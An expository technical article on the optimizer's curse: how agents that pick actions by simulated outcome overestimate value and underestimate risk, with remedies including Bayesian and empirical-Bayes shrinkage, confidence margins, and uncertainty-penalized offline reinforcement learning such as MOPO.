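# Correcting for selection bias when an agent chooses actions by simulated outcome

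## How choosing by simulated outcome makes an action look safer than it is

An agent that plans by simulation predicts where each of several possible actions would lead, then takes the one with the best prediction. Robots do this with physics programs or learned models of their surroundings. Software agents built on language models do it by asking a model what would happen if they clicked a button or ran a command. Every simulation has errors, and these differ from action to action, so the chosen action tends to be one whose simulation was too favourable. On average, it turns out worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of competing options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the effect arises even when every estimate is unbiased. A similar effect in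 auctions is the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated what the job will cost.

A *simulator* is anything that predicts the outcome of an action before the agent takes it, such as a physics program, a learned world model, or a language model asked what would happen. *Candidates* are the actions, plans, policies or answers the agent chooses among. A candidate's *score* is an estimate of how good or how risky it is, as opposed to its true value. *R-WoM* (2025), on agents that operate computers, describes the usual loop, in which a language model proposes several candidate actions, a world model simulates each of them a few steps forward, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated reward. *Best-of-N* means drawing N candidates from a proposer and keeping the one with the highest score. *Selection bias* is the expected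 gap between the chosen candidate's score and its true value that arises because the agent chose it for its score.

When an agent scores actions by value, it picks the one with the highest score, and selection bias makes that score too high. If it scores them by risk or loss instead, it picks the one with the lowest score, which is too low for the same reason. Flipping the sign of the scores turns one case into the other, so a proof that value is overestimated also proves that risk is underestimated.

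### Why unbiased scores become biased

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the pages where Smith and Winkler work through the basic cases. In the simplest, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the option with the higher estimate, which is too high unless both estimates are too low. The chosen estimate is therefore too high three times in four, and on average it overstates the value by half the fixed amount. If the two errors always go the same way, the average overstatement is zero, because choosing between the estimates no longer favors one that is too high.

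Their standard case has three options, all truly worth zero, whose estimates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the average overstatement is 0.85σ.

The result does not depend on the options being equal. Let V stand for an option's estimate and μ for its true value; let c be the option the agent chooses and b the one that is truly best. Ben-Haim's version of the proof is one line:

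V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. The right-hand side averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased and b does not depend on the estimates. So the overstatement on the left-hand side averages zero or more.

More candidates mean more bias, though each extra one adds less than the last. With equal true values and standard normal errors, the overstatement is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about two standard deviations, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, as quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of planners that search for actions inside a learned visual model, approximates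 the bias as σ√(2 ln N) for N candidates. This formula is too high for small N (it gives 2.4 for twenty candidates, where the exact figure is 1.87), but it shows how the bias grows with N. Squaring the number of candidates raises the bias by only about 40%.

The bias also depends on how far apart the options really are. Smith and Winkler spaced three options at −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the standard deviation of the errors at one. The overstatements they printed in 2006 for this case came from a faulty simulation and fall much too fast as Δ grows; Ben-Haim's notes still carry them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the right ones:

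| Separation Δ | Expected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of one, the agent chooses the best option almost three times in four, but the score of its choice is still too high by more than half a standard deviation.

### Twenty actions with the same risk

The same thing happens when an agent estimates risk by counting. Suppose it has 20 candidate actions, each with a true 10% chance of causing harm. It simulates each action 20 times and scores it by the share of runs that end in harm. The simulator is perfect, so each score is an unbiased estimate of the risk, and on average two of an action's 20 runs end in harm.

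The probability that a given action causes no harm in any of its runs is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The probability that at least one of the twenty actions has no harmful runs is 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)²⁰, or about 93%. The agent takes the action with the lowest score, so that score is usually zero. Over many repetitions, the lowest score averages about 0.4%, while the true risk is 10%, so selection bias removes nearly all of the risk from the estimate.

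Since all twenty actions are equally risky, the agent loses nothing by choosing this one over the others. It does lose if it could have done nothing or asked a person instead. A rule to act only when the risk is below 5% would block all twenty actions if it used the true figures, but when it uses the scores, the agent goes ahead 93% of the time.

Checking actions one at a time does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes a safety gate on a single action from a ranking of several candidates. It also describes a web agent that asks the language model for new candidates whenever all its current ones fall below a confidence threshold. Such a loop also selects on the score, because it stops at the first candidate that scores well. If an agent kept proposing actions with a 10% risk of failure and simulated each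 one 20 times, it would take about eight proposals on average to reach one with no simulated failures.

### Sampling error and model error

All the error in the twenty-action example is *sampling error*, which comes from having too few runs and shrinks as runs are added. The lowest of the twenty scores averages about 6% with 200 runs per action and a little under 9% with 2,000.

*Model error* comes from the simulator being wrong about the world, and more runs of the same simulator don't reduce it. If a simulator doesn't represent some harm, it estimates the risk of that harm as zero no matter how many times it runs. More runs can even make the outcome worse. Suppose one of the twenty actions instead has a true risk of 50%, all of it through a route that the simulator leaves out. This action always scores zero. With 20 runs each, two or so of the other nineteen also score zero by luck, and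 an agent that breaks ties at random takes the dangerous action about 38% of the time. With 200 runs each, every score is more precise, but the others almost never score zero, so the agent takes the dangerous action practically every time. Its true risk rises from 25% to 50%.

Model error does not always do this. Jia and colleagues point out that the damage comes from the part of the error that varies between candidates, because an error common to all of them does not change which one the agent chooses.

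Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how easily a remedy for sampling error can be mistaken for one that also corrects systematic model error. A common safeguard is sample splitting: fit one model on half of the data to choose a policy, and a second model on the other half to evaluate it. Noise that favoured the policy in the first half will not recur in the second. The safeguard therefore works if the models' predictions are otherwise unbiased, but fails if both models err in the same direction, for instance because both have too simple a form, or because the fitting procedure pulls predictions toward zero where data are sparse. To see how much this matters, Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could produce higher employment than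 a random one. Evaluation with a fitted model still gave gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem, using the same general method, had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

Language models used as simulators show both effects. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested them on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. When the model saw only the agent's own orders, it had to guess everyone else's. Plans made with GPT-6-Sol as the simulator succeeded 83.6% of the time in the simulation, but only 39.8% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the game's rules engine. The same agent playing directly in the engine succeeded 65.0% of the time. The agent did not pick these plans for their scores, so the drop from 83.6% to 39.8% is model error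 before any selection. In another test, the agent chose among up to 32 sets of orders using a smaller, fine-tuned model's predictions of the next board. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain of the agent's pick rose but the realized gain did not. More candidates did help once the researchers supplied the opponents' actual orders, which points to the model's guesses about the other players as the source of the problem.

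Good results on ordinary test data do little to rule this out, because an optimizer searches among candidates that the test data may hardly contain. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Jia and colleagues' planners scored each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and a picture of the goal. When computed on the plans' real outcomes, this distance separated successes from failures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When it was computed on the model's predictions, the area was 0.54. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a learned scorer had an accuracy of 0.88 on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward.

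Risk is also hard to predict because harm is usually rare. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when most recorded actions are harmless, a predictor can have high overall accuracy and still miss a substantial share of the risky ones. In one trace they examined, an agent received a prediction of zero risk and carried out its action without further verification. The agent could not have told from the score alone whether the action was harmless or the predictor had missed a harm, because both produce the same score.

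### An honest estimate and a better choice

An agent may use the same scores to choose an action and to estimate how well it will turn out. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes these two uses with a decision tree, where one picks the best option at each decision and estimates what the whole tree is worth if one decides that way. Taking the higher estimate can be a sensible way to choose and still overstate the tree's value. The agent needs an estimate of that value to decide whether to act at all, how much to set aside in case things go wrong, or what to tell the person who must approve the action.

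A correction may make the risk estimate more accurate without improving the choice of action. If all the scores are equally noisy and the agent has no other reason to tell the candidates apart, lowering every score by the same rule leaves the same candidate on top. The twenty actions meet these conditions, so a correction can bring the reported risk of the chosen action back toward 10% but cannot lead the agent to a safer one, because none of the twenty is safer than the rest.

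When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change the choice as well as the estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with a noisy count and the size of the noise. One label reads 50 and has practically no noise. The other nine labels are each off by the difference between two throws of a twenty-sided die, and they range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the labels at face value picks the box labeled 60. But all nine noisy boxes hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the best choice. A correction that takes more off the noisier labels would have led to that box.

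Jia and colleagues derive bounds that distinguish between the loss from choosing a worse candidate and the understatement in the chosen candidate's score. They assume a fixed set of N candidates and errors that average zero and are independent of the true costs. The loss, which is the amount by which the chosen candidate's true cost exceeds the best candidate's, is then at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. The understatement is about σ√(2 ln N) when the candidates' true costs hardly differ. If the candidates are identical, the loss is zero, however large the understatement.

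Four remedies are in use, and they differ in which of the two aims they serve and which errors they can address. *Shrinkage* moves each estimate toward a prior or a group average, and moves noisier estimates further, as in the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose. *Pessimism* ranks candidates by the score minus a penalty for uncertainty or, for a risk, by the estimate plus a margin. One common measure of that uncertainty is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of predictions among several separately trained models. *Limiting the search* means scoring fewer candidates, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky error to put a candidate first. This can help because the true quality of a best-of-N pick may fall once N is large. *Fresh validation* evaluates the chosen candidate again, with data, runs or an evaluator not used to choose it.

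## Bayesian shrinkage: Smith and Winkler's adjustment of estimated values

*The Optimizer's Curse*, the paper that named the problem, also proposes a remedy. Smith and Winkler advise analysts to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what they would have expected of the option before analysing it. They call this "disciplined skepticism". An executive told that a project will earn ten times as much as any before it will probably doubt the figure anyway, and the method gives her a rule for how much to lower it.

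According to a passage reproduced in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the method requires a prior distribution and a model of the errors. The prior describes how the options' true values vary before anyone has estimated them, and the error model describes how far an estimate tends to fall from the true value. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior distribution for each option's true value, given the estimates. The agent then takes the option with the highest posterior mean.

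### The normal case

Suppose the true values μ vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate V varies around its true value with standard deviation σ, both normally. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so the posterior density of μ is proportional to

exp( −(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ² )

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is normal too, and its mean lies where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives

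posterior mean = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. When errors are small compared with the real differences between options, w is close to one and the adjustment hardly changes the estimate. When errors are as large as the real differences, w is one half, and the agent counts only half of any option's apparent advantage.

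An agent that chooses by posterior mean should not expect to be disappointed. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof. Any set of estimates determines the posterior means, and therefore which option the agent chooses. That option's posterior mean is, by definition, its true value averaged over everything still uncertain. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so zero overall.

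In a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler explain that a raw estimate is unbiased for a given true value, while a posterior mean is unbiased for a given set of estimates. The agent needs the posterior mean because, when it chooses, it knows the estimates but not the true values.

If the true values of three options have a standard deviation of one, and so do the errors in their estimates, the highest estimate averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages 0.60. Here w is one half, so the adjusted estimate also averages 0.60.

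*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a proof that the method also leads to better choices on average. For any set of estimates, the option with the highest posterior mean has an expected true value at least as high as any other option's, including the option with the highest raw estimate.

The post's author was puzzled that the adjusted estimates could be free of the raw estimates' bias when the prior is very wide, since w is then nearly one and the two sets of estimates are practically the same. The proof requires the true values to come from the prior that the agent uses. If the true values do vary that widely, the options lie so far apart that the agent hardly ever picks the wrong one, and there is little bias to remove. If they do not, the proof does not apply. In the example with three options, an agent that set the prior's standard deviation to 2 instead of 1 would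 expect 0.96 on average and get 0.60. An agent that set it to 0.5 would expect 0.24 and get 0.60.

### When the adjustment changes the choice

Suppose an agent compares two actions by the loss each would cause, so lower is better. Losses from actions of this kind have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The simulator puts the loss from action A at 2, with an error of 4 (one standard deviation), and the loss from action B at 4, with an error of 1. At face value A is better. The weights are 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36 for A and 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90 for B, which gives

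A: 10 + 0.36 × (2 − 10) = 7.1

B: 10 + 0.90 × (4 − 10) = 4.6

So the agent should take B. A loss of 2 would be very unusual for an action of this kind, and the simulation of A is too noisy to establish it. Under these assumptions, there is about an 84% chance that B's true loss is lower than A's.

With equal errors and a common prior, all the candidates share one m and one w, so the formula doesn't change their ranking. If both simulations had an error of 4, the adjusted losses would be 7.1 for A and 7.8 for B, so A would still be better. But the adjustment can change how a candidate compares with an option outside the set. If doing nothing would bring a certain loss of 6, A looks better than doing nothing before the adjustment and worse after it.

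### A prior for the twenty actions

For a risk that an agent estimates by counting, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. A Beta(a, b) prior has a mean of a/(a + b), and it has the same effect on the estimate as a + b earlier runs of which a ended in harm. After h harmful runs out of n,

posterior mean = (a + h)/(a + b + n)

This again has the form m + w(V − m), where m = a/(a + b), V = h/n and w = n/(a + b + n).

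In the earlier example, each of twenty actions had a true risk of 10%, and the action the agent chose usually caused no harm in its 20 runs. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, whose mean is 10%, the adjusted estimate for that action is (1 + 0)/(10 + 20), or 3.3%. This is closer to the true risk than the unadjusted estimate of zero, but it is only a third of the true risk, and an agent with a limit of 5% would still take the action.

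The Beta(1, 9) prior has the right mean but too much spread. It implies that about a sixth of all actions carry a risk below 2% and about 4% carry a risk above 30%. If risks varied that much, actions that caused no harm in 20 runs would carry an average risk of 3.3%. But all twenty actions here have the same risk, so a clean record is pure luck. A Beta(10, 90) prior, which has the same mean and a third of the spread, gives an estimate of 8.3%.

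The agent can estimate the spread from all twenty results instead of guessing it, which statisticians call *empirical Bayes*. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, describes three steps for problems such as estimating how much each school in a city adds to its pupils' test scores. The first step is to estimate each school's effect and its standard error. The second is to work out the prior from all the estimates, and the third is to use that prior to shrink each estimate. For a normal prior, the mean is the average of the estimates. The variance is the average of (V − mean)² − σ², where subtracting σ² removes the scatter that noise alone would produce.

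Suppose 40 of the agent's 400 runs end in harm. Two actions have no harmful runs, five have one, seven have two, four have three, one has four and one has five. These counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.5. If every action had a risk of 10%, chance alone would give a variance of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. The observed variance is no larger than this, so the agent sets the prior variance to zero. This makes w zero, so every action gets an estimated risk of 10% and the 5% limit blocks them all.

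Other sets of runs would give less exact results. If the variance were 2.4, w would be (2.4 − 1.8)/2.4, or one quarter, and the estimate for an action with no harmful runs would be 7.5%, which is still much closer to the truth than 3.3%.

The same procedure shrinks the estimates less when the actions' true risks differ. If ten actions had a risk of 2% and ten had a risk of 18%, the variance of the counts would be about 4.2, and an action with no harmful runs would get an estimated risk of about 4%. The agent would go ahead with it and would usually be right to, because such actions would have a true risk of 2.4% on average.

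Smith and Winkler have a version of this idea for cases where the analyst also has some outside knowledge. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, they use a hierarchical prior (a prior whose own mean is uncertain), which shrinks each estimate toward a mixture of the analyst's prior mean and the average of the estimates. Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he and two co-authors independently arrived at hierarchical Bayes in 2007, for decision trees with many two-way choices.

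### Does a posterior need correcting for selection?

The proof that using the posterior mean does not lead to disappointment doesn't involve how many candidates the agent considered or how it chose among them. Statisticians have disagreed about whether selection can be ignored in this way. Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior needs no adjustment for selection, because it already takes the observed data into account, and data that might have been seen instead are irrelevant. Daniel Yekutieli and others later showed that this holds only under certain assumptions.

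*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with two examples from online experiments, in which a company tries a change on a random subset of its users and compares them with the rest. The posterior needs no correction when the company tests many different changes, launches those whose results pass a threshold, and estimates the effects of those it launched. It does need correction when the company tests a single change many times and estimates the effect from only the tests that passed.

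In their proof for the case of many changes, each change has a true effect and an estimate, and the company keeps the changes whose estimates pass. It keeps either all or none of the changes with a given estimate, so if it keeps them, their true effects have the same distribution as before selection. The probability of selection cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. With a single change, there is only one true effect, and the failed tests carried information about it that the company has discarded.

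The twenty actions resemble the single change because they all have the same risk. An agent that applies Beta(1, 9) to the winner alone ignores nineteen other measurements of that risk. If it knew the actions were alike and applied the prior to all 400 runs, it would estimate the risk as (1 + 40)/(10 + 400), or exactly 10%. The posterior for the winner alone is wrong because the prior treats the risks as separate when they are the same. A further correction for selection would compensate for that error.

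An alternative is to leave out the prior and model the selection, by calculating how likely each estimate is given that it passed the threshold. Geneticists use this conditional likelihood for gene variants that they report only when the evidence is strong enough. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies*, found that Bayesian estimates varied less than conditional-likelihood ones and did better in studies with low power, where the winner's curse is worst.

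### Where the prior comes from

The most common objection to the method is that nobody knows the right prior. Ben-Haim presents Smith and Winkler's solution in his lecture notes and then asks where the distributions should come from. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects more strongly that the adjusted estimates still depend on earlier guesses about value and noise, so the method may only hide old mistakes.

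In the example, the choice between the two actions depends on the prior. B wins if losses vary with a standard deviation of 3, but A wins if the standard deviation is above about 6.6. A also wins if the mean loss is below about 5.3 rather than 10. An agent that had never taken actions of this kind would have little basis for choosing among these priors.

Ben-Haim's own alternative doesn't need a prior. The agent sets a limit, the worst loss it can accept, and calculates how far off each estimate could be, in multiples of its error, before the loss exceeded that limit. If the limit is 10, A's estimate can be off by (10 − 2)/4 = 2 errors and B's by (10 − 4)/1 = 6, so B is more robust. If the limit is below about 4.7, A is more robust, so the choice can depend on where the agent sets the limit.

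An agent also can't avoid the problem by refusing to use a prior, because taking the scores at face value means setting w to one, as an infinitely wide prior would. That is usually a worse guess than a rough prior based on similar actions. Even a prior that is too wide removes part of the bias. In the three-option example, doubling the prior's standard deviation left an average disappointment of 0.36, compared with 0.60 with no adjustment.

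When there are many candidates, the agent can estimate the prior. Walters stresses that such a prior describes how the true values vary, not anyone's beliefs. One worry is that the candidates may not be random draws from anything, since a study of Boston's schools, for example, already includes all of them. Walters replies with a theorem of James and Stein, which shows that shrinkage of this form reduces the total squared error even if the normal model is wrong. This reply is strong when someone will use all the estimates, as a school authority might, but weaker for an agent that acts on only one, because a lower total error does not guarantee a lower error for the top-ranked candidate. With only two candidates, like A and B, the agent also has hardly any data from which to estimate a spread.

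### Shrinkage in online experiments

Online experiments suit empirical Bayes because large platforms run thousands of them and can estimate the prior from past results. The usual approach, which Mudd and colleagues at Meta call global shrinkage, shrinks every result toward the same mean with the same prior variance τ². It reduces all estimates with the same error by the same proportion, so it shrinks an estimate heavily even when the change has a truly exceptional effect.

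Their method, Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, gives each experiment its own prior variance. In the full model this variance is the shared τ² multiplied by a local factor, which has a prior of its own. To avoid slow computation, they fix the local factor at its most likely value given the experiment's result. With a prior mean of zero, the prior variance for an experiment with estimate V is then

(V² + τ²)/4

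A large estimate therefore gets a wide prior and keeps most of its size. With τ and σ both equal to one, the formulas give:

| Raw estimate | After global shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

Neither method changes the ranking of results with equal errors. The hybrid also uses each estimate twice, once to set the prior variance and once as the measurement, so a result that is large by luck is shrunk less.

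Mudd and colleagues compared raw estimates, global shrinkage and the hybrid in simulations. When the prior was correct, global shrinkage removed the bias among the selected experiments whatever the threshold, and no other method could be expected to do better. When the mean of the true effects was well above the prior's mean of zero, global shrinkage shrank the estimates too much and the hybrid did better. Global shrinkage did worse than even the raw estimates when the true effects came from a distribution with very heavy tails, so that a few were enormous.

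They also simulated hidden selection, in which a company launches a change only if it does well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but analyses only one. This breaks the condition in the proof, because changes with the same estimate on the analysed measure may pass or fail because of the other. As the correlation between the two measures rose, global shrinkage lowered the estimates far too much. The hybrid had less bias, but its mean squared error remained higher than that of global shrinkage.

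Their real data came from 167 experiments at Meta that the company had repeated on new samples. The average difference between a method's estimate and the repeated result, in thousandths, was 1.28 for the raw estimates, 1.12 for global shrinkage and 1.01 for the hybrid. The hybrid reduced the error by about 21%, and since the repeated results are noisy too, the improvement relative to the true effects may be larger. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in a shorter first version under the same title, also report the coverage of the methods' 90% intervals, which was 92% for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. The raw intervals were therefore already well calibrated in this set, and shrinkage improved only the point estimates.

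### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place

Shrinkage adjusts each score using a prior, so it corrects poorly for an error that moves all the scores together. Smith and Winkler, in the pages Ben-Haim reproduces, mention rival plans for developing an oil field that all rely on one estimate of the amount of oil. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good. The company may still pick the best plan, but it may drill when it should not. In the normal formula, an error e in every score moves every adjusted value by w × e, provided the prior mean comes from outside the simulator. If the agent estimates the prior mean from the scores, the mean also moves by e, and the adjustment removes none of the error. Suppose the simulator leaves out a harm that adds ten percentage points to the risk of each of the twenty actions. Empirical Bayes still gives 10%, but the true risk is 20%.

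The beta formula has a related problem when the simulator omits a danger of a single action. With a Beta(1, 9) prior and no harmful runs, the estimated risk falls from 3.3% after 20 runs to 0.5% after 200 and 0.05% after 2,000, even if the true risk is 50%. The weight w rises toward one because the formula includes only sampling error. The agent would have to include model error in the error variance, and it can learn the size of that error only by comparing predictions with real outcomes.

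Errors with heavy tails are harder still to correct for. Suppose the true values and the ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of one, but one score in a hundred comes from a faulty simulation whose error has a standard deviation of 100. An agent that assumes all errors are normal with a standard deviation of one shrinks a score of 10 to 5. The correct posterior mean is practically zero, because a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a faulty simulation. A score of 3 is probably sound, and its posterior mean is about 1.5. The candidate with a score of 3 is therefore the better choice, even though both candidates have the same prior and the same error distribution, which would preserve the ranking if the errors were normal.

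Hybrid shrinkage would make this worse, since it only reduces the score of 10 to 9.6. It works well when a few candidates are truly exceptional and large simulation errors are rare. If a few simulations are badly wrong instead, an extreme score needs more shrinkage than the normal formula gives. The agent cannot tell from the score alone whether it came from an exceptional candidate or a bad simulation.

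## Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning: MOPO, and NEUBAY's case against them

Shrinkage requires a prior, which an agent may not have. An agent without one can instead penalize uncertain scores, using only an estimate of how far off each score could be. Much of the work on this approach, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn to act from previously collected data alone.

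Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*, to collect as much reward as possible. Normally the policy improves by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains it only on a fixed dataset of past steps, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. This would be useful in medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous but records are plentiful.

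One approach is to fit a model to the dataset that predicts the reward and the next state, and then train the policy inside the model. The model is then the simulator, and the candidates are all the policies that training could arrive at. Training searches for the policy with the highest predicted *return*, which is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy can raise its predicted return by acting better, or by moving into states that the dataset hardly covers, where some of the model's mistakes are favourable. Real trial and error would expose these mistakes, but offline training doesn't. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, observed this in simulated bodies learning to walk. Policies trained in a model with no safeguard against this improved at first, but with three of the four bodies they quickly got worse after a few hundred updates.

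Jin, Yang and Wang split the resulting loss into parts in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). One part is selection bias, which they call spurious correlation. It arises because the policy and the errors in its scores come from the same data. Another part, intrinsic uncertainty, arises because the data may contain little information about what the best policy would do. They show that a penalty can remove the spurious correlation, but that no method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty.

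### A penalty on a single decision

Suppose an agent has ten actions, and the reward from each varies between trials with a standard deviation of one. The dataset has 100 trials of one action, whose true value is 0.5, and one trial of each of the other nine, whose true values are all zero. The highest of those nine rewards averages about 1.5, so an agent that compares average rewards picks a worthless action 96% of the time. If the agent first subtracts two standard errors from each average, the action with 100 trials scores about 0.3. A worthless action beats that only if its one reward is above 2.3, and the agent picks one less than 10% of the time.

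The general argument takes one line. As before, let V be an action's score and μ its true value, and let b be the best action. Suppose that Γ is a bound on the error, so that V and μ never differ by more than Γ for any action, and let c be the action with the highest V − Γ. Then

μ(c) ≥ V(c) − Γ(c) ≥ V(b) − Γ(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2Γ(b)

The outer steps hold because Γ bounds the error, and the middle one holds because c has the highest penalized score. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(b), which depends only on how well the data cover the best action, no matter how many other actions there are or how rarely they were tried. Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives a loss of up to Γ(b) + Γ(c), and c may be the least-tried action.

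The penalized score also doesn't overestimate the chosen action's value, since the first step shows that the action is worth at least that much. The drawback is that Γ has to hold for every action at once.

Jin and colleagues extend this to a sequence of decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It works backward from the last step. At each step it estimates from the data what each action would earn immediately and afterwards, subtracts Γ, takes the action with the highest result and passes that value back to the step before. If Γ bounds the estimation error for every state, action and step, then

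loss ≤ 2 × (the sum of Γ over all steps, averaged over the paths the best policy would take)

So the dataset only has to cover the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better with the same data when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They assume the data come from the environment where the policy will act.

Kidambi and colleagues tested how much coverage matters by training on two datasets of the same size, one from a partly trained policy and one from random actions. A one-legged hopper reached a return of 3,642 with the partly trained policy's data and 2,354 with the random data. For a four-legged ant, the returns were 3,663 and 1,001.

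The guarantee also depends on the size of Γ. For a decision problem with H steps and a dataset with n trials of an action, a simple bound is proportional to H/√n, which allows for the widest possible spread of outcomes. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes this bound as overly pessimistic. A tighter bound uses the variance observed in the data, so it penalizes an action less when its outcomes are consistent.

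Even with a tight bound, a penalized agent can miss the best action if that action is rare in the data. In the example with ten actions, suppose one of the nine rarely tried actions were worth 1, twice as much as the well-tried one. The penalized agent would pick it only about one time in ten. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

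In the worst case, where the best action may be the least tried, the argument gives pessimism no advantage, because both bounds allow a loss of twice the largest Γ. A penalty can make an agent pass over a good action that was rarely tried, while an agent without one can choose a rarely tried action that is bad but looks good. The case for pessimism therefore depends on expecting that whoever collected the data already acted fairly well, so that good actions appear often. Records of skilled drivers would probably meet this condition, but a log of random actions would not.

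### Upper bounds for the twenty actions

When an agent scores actions by risk, pessimism means adding a margin. A common margin is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest risk at which so good a result would still occur 5% of the time. The action that the agent chooses from the twenty has usually caused no harm in its 20 runs, so its bound p satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 13.9%. This is above the true risk of 10%, and an agent with a limit of 5% would no longer act.

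However, the 95% applies to an action picked in advance. If all twenty actions had a risk of 15%, at least one would complete its runs without harm about 55% of the time, and the agent would then report a bound of 13.9%, which is too low. For all twenty bounds to hold at once with at least 95% probability, the agent can divide the 5% by twenty and solve (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.0025, which gives a bound of 25.9%.

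This bound needs no prior and holds whatever the true risks, but it is a poor estimate. Empirical Bayes gave exactly 10% from the same kind of data. The bound also blocks safe actions. With 20 runs each, even an action with no risk would fail the 5% limit. It would need 59 runs without harm to pass, or 117 with the correction for twenty candidates.

As with shrinkage, the margin can change the choice only when some actions have more runs than others. An action with no harm in 20 runs has an upper bound of about 14% on its harm rate, while one with harm in 8 of 200 runs has a bound of about 7%. The pessimistic agent chooses the second, even though its raw score is worse.

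Like the beta formula, the margin covers only sampling error. Γ would also have to include model error to protect against a danger the simulator leaves out.

### MOPO's penalized reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built a penalty for model error into the training of policies. MOPO stands for model-based offline policy optimization. It first trains an ensemble of neural networks on the dataset. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts a normal distribution for the reward and the next state, with a mean and a standard deviation. MOPO then takes states from the dataset and lets the current policy act from them for a few steps, with a randomly picked network supplying the outcome of each step. Such an imagined run is called a rollout. For every imagined step MOPO replaces the predicted reward r with

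r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for state s and action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves the policy on a mixture of real and imagined steps, and the cycle repeats.

The argument for this reward is that it makes the predicted return a lower bound on the true one. Imagine running a policy for j steps in the model and the rest of the way in the real environment. With j at zero this gives the true return, and as j grows it approaches the return that the model predicts. Each increase in j moves one more step into the model. The return then changes by the difference between the value of the state that the model predicts and the value of the state that would really follow. Yu and colleagues call this difference G. If a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, adding up the changes gives

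predicted return − true return = γ × (expected discounted sum of G along the path in the model)

Now suppose that u bounds the model's error everywhere, in the sense that G is never larger in size than c × u for some constant c. With λ = γc, it follows that

true return ≥ expected discounted sum of r − λu along the path in the model

MOPO maximizes the right-hand side. Because the inequality holds for every policy, it holds for the one training selects, however many policies were searched. By the same reasoning as for a single decision above, this policy's true return is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the uncertainty π encounters in the model. The policy that collected the data should encounter very little uncertainty, so the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

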